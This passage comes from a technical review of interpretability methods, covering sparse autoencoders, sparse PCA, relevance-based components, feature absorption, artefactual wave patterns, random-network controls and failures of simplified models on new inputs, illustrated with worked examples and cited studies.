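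Deshpande's method adds a term to the SAE's training objective. For a batch of inputs, it draws random target values and fits two linear predictors with a ridge penalty, one to the original activations and one to the reconstructions. The added term penalises disagreement between their predictions. The SAE learns to preserve what a linear predictor can recover from the activations, as well as the activations themselves.

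Treating all targets equally would not rescue the difference between neurons 1 and 2. Deshpande shows that if the only restriction is the number of components, the best choice is still the leading principal components. What changes is the cost of leaving one out. In place of its variance v, the cost is

(v/(v + λ))²,

where λ is the strength of the ridge penalty. With λ = 0.2, omitting the four-neuron component of variance 1.6 costs 0.79 and omitting one of variance 0.2 costs 0.25. The ratio falls from 8 to about 3.2, but the order is the same. To keep the difference in a two-component description, the investigator would have to give targets that depend on it more than 3.2 times as much weight as the others. That requires knowing in advance that the difference matters.

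On one layer of GPT-2, the method reduced disagreement between the predictors by 10.6 to 11.4% in three pairs of training runs, with practically the same reconstruction error and sparsity. About two thirds of random targets became clearly easier to preserve, but 9 to 10% became clearly harder. The new term made each SAE training step 21.3% slower.

A reconstruction can also preserve what a new predictor can recover without preserving what the network itself does, because the network's later layers are not refitted to the reconstruction. On ordinary text, the new SAEs disturbed GPT-2's output probabilities slightly less than standard ones, but accuracy on the recipient-naming task described earlier was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower. In a test on Pythia-160M, small sets of the new directions were no better at identifying known concepts. Deshpande therefore treats recoverable information,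 the network's behaviour and clean concepts as separate properties that each need their own test.

### Relevance and loss in place of variance

A more direct repair is to look for directions that contribute to a particular output. Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, do this with principal relevant component analysis (PRCA). For each input, the method uses the activation a and a "context vector" c, which measures how the chosen output responds to each neuron. It then finds the matrix U that maximises

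E[(Uᵀa)ᵀ(Uᵀc)], subject to UᵀU = I.

If c equalled a, this would be the average squared length of the activation within the subspace, which is what PCA maximises on centred data. PRCA replaces one of the two copies of the activation with the network's response to it, so a direction that has no effect on the output contributes nothing, however much the activation varies along it.

In the four-neuron layer, let the output be neuron 1 minus neuron 2, so that the context vector is (1,−1,0,0) on every input. Suppose the mean activation over a chosen set of inputs is (0.5,−0.5,0,0), so neuron 1 exceeds neuron 2 by 1 on average. The most relevant direction is then (1,−1,0,0)/√2, which accounts for the whole average output. PRCA's first component is therefore one that PCA would rank third at best. This result depends on the choice of inputs, because over all inputs the positive and negative differences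 cancel and every direction has an average relevance of zero.

Chormai and colleagues applied the idea to image classifiers. Their related method, which looks for several distinct relevant subspaces, split one network's evidence for "basketball" into the court, the players' outfits, their faces and the ball. Choosing which output to explain is easy for a classifier with a modest number of labels. It is harder for a language model, which has tens of thousands of possible next tokens, because a direction that is irrelevant to one token may be vital to another. The context vector also depends on which of several attribution methods is used to divide an output among the values that produced it.

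PRCA's directions can still involve every neuron, but an investigator could limit the number of neurons in the same way as in sparse PCA. For a single direction u, PRCA maximizes uᵀMu, where M is the average of (acᵀ + caᵀ)/2. Sparse PCA maximizes the same expression with the covariance matrix in place of M. M may have negative eigenvalues, which some algorithms can't handle, but adding a large enough constant to its diagonal removes them without changing the ranking of directions.

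Fitting the description to the network's loss avoids having to choose a single output, but it takes more computation. Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, note that earlier SAE methods of this kind needed many computationally intensive backward passes through the language model, and that inserting their reconstructions still raised the loss significantly. Sparse PCA normally needs only the covariance matrix, but with this objective it would have to rerun the later layers whenever the components change. Deshpande mentions a compromise for SAEs that takes less computation, which is to train on reconstruction error first and then add a short final phase that also penalises changes in the model's output probabilities.

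Chen and colleagues instead kept the SAE fixed and fine-tuned the language model with small low-rank changes to its parameters. This makes the model work better with the SAE's reconstructions. But the explanation then describes the adapted model, so anyone who wants to explain the original has to show that the two models still compute in the same way.

### Feature absorption

Sparsity can also distort the concepts in a description. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) describe an effect they call feature absorption. They found an SAE direction in Gemma 2 2B that seemed to detect tokens starting with the letter S. It was active on most such tokens but not on "short". A direction specific to the word "short" was active instead, and it also carried the information about the first letter.

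The cause is a hierarchy of concepts, in which a specific concept is present only when a general one is. Let g be the direction for the general concept, such as "starts with S", and s the perpendicular direction for the specific one, such as "short", both of length 1. The activation for an S-word is then either g or g + s. A faithful SAE would have one direction for each concept, and both would be active on "short". But suppose an SAE computes two scores, the dot products of the activation with g − s and with s, and reconstructs the activation as the first score times g plus the second times g + s. On an ordinary S-word, the scores are 1 and 0, so the reconstruction is g. On "short", the scores are 1 − 1 = 0 and 1, so the reconstruction is g + s. Both reconstructions are exact, and each uses only one active direction.

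If the general concept is present on 25% of inputs and the specific one on 5%, the faithful version has 0.30 active directions on average and the absorbed version 0.25. The objective therefore favours absorption, and Chanin and colleagues observed absorption when they trained SAEs on artificial data with these frequencies. Two other features that appeared independently were unaffected. The earlier example of birds and other animals showed the same preference for narrow categories, but absorption also produces a direction that looks general and has unexpected gaps.

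To confirm that the model used the absorbed information, the researchers asked it for the first letter of "short" and removed SAE directions one at a time. The "short" direction had by far the largest effect. After they removed its component along a separately trained "starts with S" direction, the "short" direction no longer had a significant effect. They then ran a version of this test on hundreds of SAEs and found absorption in all of them, with higher rates in larger and sparser dictionaries.

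The test requires labelled examples, which are easy to get for first letters but not for something like deception. It also stops working after layer 17 of this model, because by then attention has moved the information about the letter to another token. The researchers think their rates are probably underestimates, because they counted only cases in which a single direction clearly took over.

This argument does not carry over directly to sparse PCA. The saving comes from switching off a score, but sparse PCA penalises nonzero weights or loadings rather than nonzero scores, and absorption usually increases the number of nonzero weights and loadings. Suppose g and s each involve 20 neurons, with none in common. The faithful components have 40 nonzero weights and 40 nonzero loadings. The absorbed version has 60 of each, because its weights are g − s and s, and its loadings are g and g + s.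 A method that uses the same coefficients as weights and loadings can't represent the absorbed version. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* similarly reports that forcing an SAE to use the same directions for both purposes removes absorption in toy models.

However, if the specific concept reverses most of the general concept's effect on the neurons, g + s may involve fewer neurons than s, and a limit on loadings would then favour absorption.

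Limiting the number of neurons in a component can create similar gaps for a different reason. Suppose a later layer recognises animals by adding up ten neurons, each of which responds to a different kind of animal. A component with five of these neurons may look like an animal detector, but it misses the other five kinds. The top-scoring inputs would all be animals, so they would not reveal the gap. An investigator has to look for animals that score low, which again requires labelled examples. Allowing all ten neurons fixes the component but makes the description longer.

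The main fix for SAEs is to train nested dictionaries. *Learning Multilevel Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* requires the smaller dictionaries to reconstruct the activations without using the larger ones. A more specific direction outside a small dictionary then can't compensate in that dictionary's reconstruction when a general direction fails to activate. This reduced absorption and improved the removal of chosen concepts, but made reconstruction slightly worse.

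### Patterns that come from the data

Components can also reflect the inputs, or the way PCA works, rather than anything the network has learned. PCA can produce phantom oscillations, wave-like patterns that appear even when the data contain no waves. Kitouni and colleagues explain that these can arise from noise, from small misalignments between observations, or from data that vary smoothly along a continuum such as time. Each component then has its own frequency, and the lower-frequency waves explain more variance.

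A worked example in *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* shows how misalignment causes this in recordings of biological neurons. Every neuron has the same single bump of activity over time, z(t), scaled by its own factor aᵢ. If the bumps coincide, one component describes them all. Now shift each neuron's bump by a small amount τᵢ. The activity becomes approximately

aᵢz(t) + aᵢτᵢz′(t),

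where z′ is the slope of the bump. The slope is positive on the way up and negative on the way down, so a second component appears that looks like a wave. An observer might take it for a separate process, although it comes entirely from the shifts.

Smoothness alone can produce wave-shaped principal components. In a different set of four neurons, arranged in a ring, each has variance 1, a correlation of 0.5 with each of its two neighbours and no correlation with the neuron opposite. The principal components are (1,1,1,1)/2, with variance 2, then (1,0,−1,0)/√2 and (0,1,0,−1)/√2, with variance 1 each, and finally (1,−1,1,−1)/2, with variance 0. Around the ring, these are a constant and waves of increasing frequency, although nothing in the data oscillates and the only structure is the correlation between neighbours.

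Sparse PCA avoids the waves but can create a different false impression. The best two-neuron component of the ring is any pair of neighbours, with variance 1.5. Pairing neuron 1 with 2 and 3 with 4 explains 75% of the variance, the most that any two components can explain. Pairing 2 with 3 and 4 with 1 explains just as much. Either description suggests two groups with a boundary between them, although the ring has no boundaries. A slight irregularity in the correlations would break the tie between the two pairings but still leave a continuum divided into parts. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, point out that such methods optimise particular statistical properties of the data, and that the result need not agree with the most intuitive explanation.

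Intervening on the pattern can show whether it is real. In their networks trained on atomic nuclei, Kitouni and colleagues found that the vectors representing the numbers of protons and neutrons formed a helix along the leading principal components. A helix consists largely of waves, so they had reason to suspect an artefact. To test this, they fitted a mathematical helix to the vectors and changed its shape. Stretching it shifted the predicted binding energies by a roughly constant amount, and widening it sharpened their downward curves, so the network was using the helix. Such tests require a specific hypothesis about the shape, which the researchers could compare with decades of nuclear theory. For a language model, an easier first check would be to generate random data with the same smoothness and see whether PCA produces the same pattern.

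An untrained network, recommended earlier as a control for stability, is also a useful control for descriptions. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random parameters. They scored automated descriptions of the SAE directions by how well the descriptions identified the tokens on which each direction was active. In many settings, especially with the larger models, trained and random networks had similar description scores and similar results on several measures of reconstruction. Description scores fell to near chance only when the researchers gave every token a new random representation each time it appeared.

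A random network can pass such tests because text already has structure. The word "river" has the same initial vector every time it appears, and random layers may keep that vector distinct enough from those of other words for an SAE to find a "river" direction. The description would be accurate even though the network had learned nothing about rivers. Heap and colleagues did find that directions in later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, while those in random models mostly remained tied to one or a few. They present this measure as preliminary and stress that their results do not show that SAEs miss what trained networks learn.

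An investigator can repeat the whole sparse PCA analysis on at least one random network and compare the components' variance explained and descriptions with the originals. Retained performance isn't useful in this comparison because a random network has no performance to retain. The comparison can show whether the scores as a whole are informative, but not which components reflect learning.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized parts of the SAEs instead of the network. They trained SAEs on real language models but fixed some of the SAEs' parameters at random values, or kept each direction close to its random starting point. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 on a test of editing the model's knowledge. The results are weaker evidence against ordinary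 SAEs when the directions could move, because keeping a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the starting point still leaves up to 36% of a direction's squared length free to change.

Their test on artificial data is clearer because they knew the true features. They generated activations from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, some far more common than others. Four types of SAE each explained 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the features and the best recovered 43%, mainly the most common ones. A comparable baseline for sparse PCA would be to choose each component's neurons at random and fit only the coefficients. If the neurons sparse PCA selects don't retain clearly more performance than random ones, identifying them explains little about the network.

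### New inputs

An explanation fitted on one set of inputs may fail on another. Suppose neurons 1 and 2 become uncorrelated on new inputs, while everything else stays the same. The component (1,1,0,0)/√2 then has variance 1 instead of 1.8, and the same two components together explain 70% of the variance instead of 90%.

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested this with small transformers trained to match brackets. To choose the correct closing bracket, a model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. It does this with attention, which compares a query vector for the current token with a key vector for each earlier token. The researchers applied a singular value decomposition to the keys and queries from 1,000 training sequences, kept only the leading directions, and ran the model with these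 simplified keys and queries.

With as few as four directions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. Someone who trusted the simplification would have wrongly expected the original to fail. With eight directions, the simplified model also failed at some levels of nesting just beyond those in training, where the original succeeded. The leading directions seem to have captured coarse properties, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, which were enough for familiar cases but not for harder ones.

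A simplified model can also make the original look more capable than it is. In another simplification, the researchers made the model attend only to the single best-matching token, and this version did slightly better than the original on deeply nested brackets.

Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in somewhat larger models trained to complete Java code. Simplified attention matched the original less well on other programming languages, though not on Java with deeper nesting. The gap was largest when the model had to repeat a word from earlier in the code. For one attention head, agreement with the original was 75% on Java and as low as 61% on other languages. All of these models were small, and the experiments used dense directions, so they didn't test sparse components. But the cause, a low-variance signal that matters only in unfamiliar cases, would also affect sparse PCA.

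The test is to measure retained performance on different kinds of input from those in the fitting data, not only on held-out documents from the same source. Friedman and colleagues expect that fitting the components on a wider range of inputs will help in some cases, but sparse PCA may discard a signal with little variance even when the data include it.

In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) argue that training on broader data also has a drawback, because an SAE of fixed size then uses its capacity on common, generic patterns. They trained SAEs for Gemma 2 models exclusively on 195,000 clinical questions and answers, which improved both reconstruction and interpretability on medical text. Such a specialised description has to be refitted for each domain and gives little assurance about how the model behaves elsewhere.
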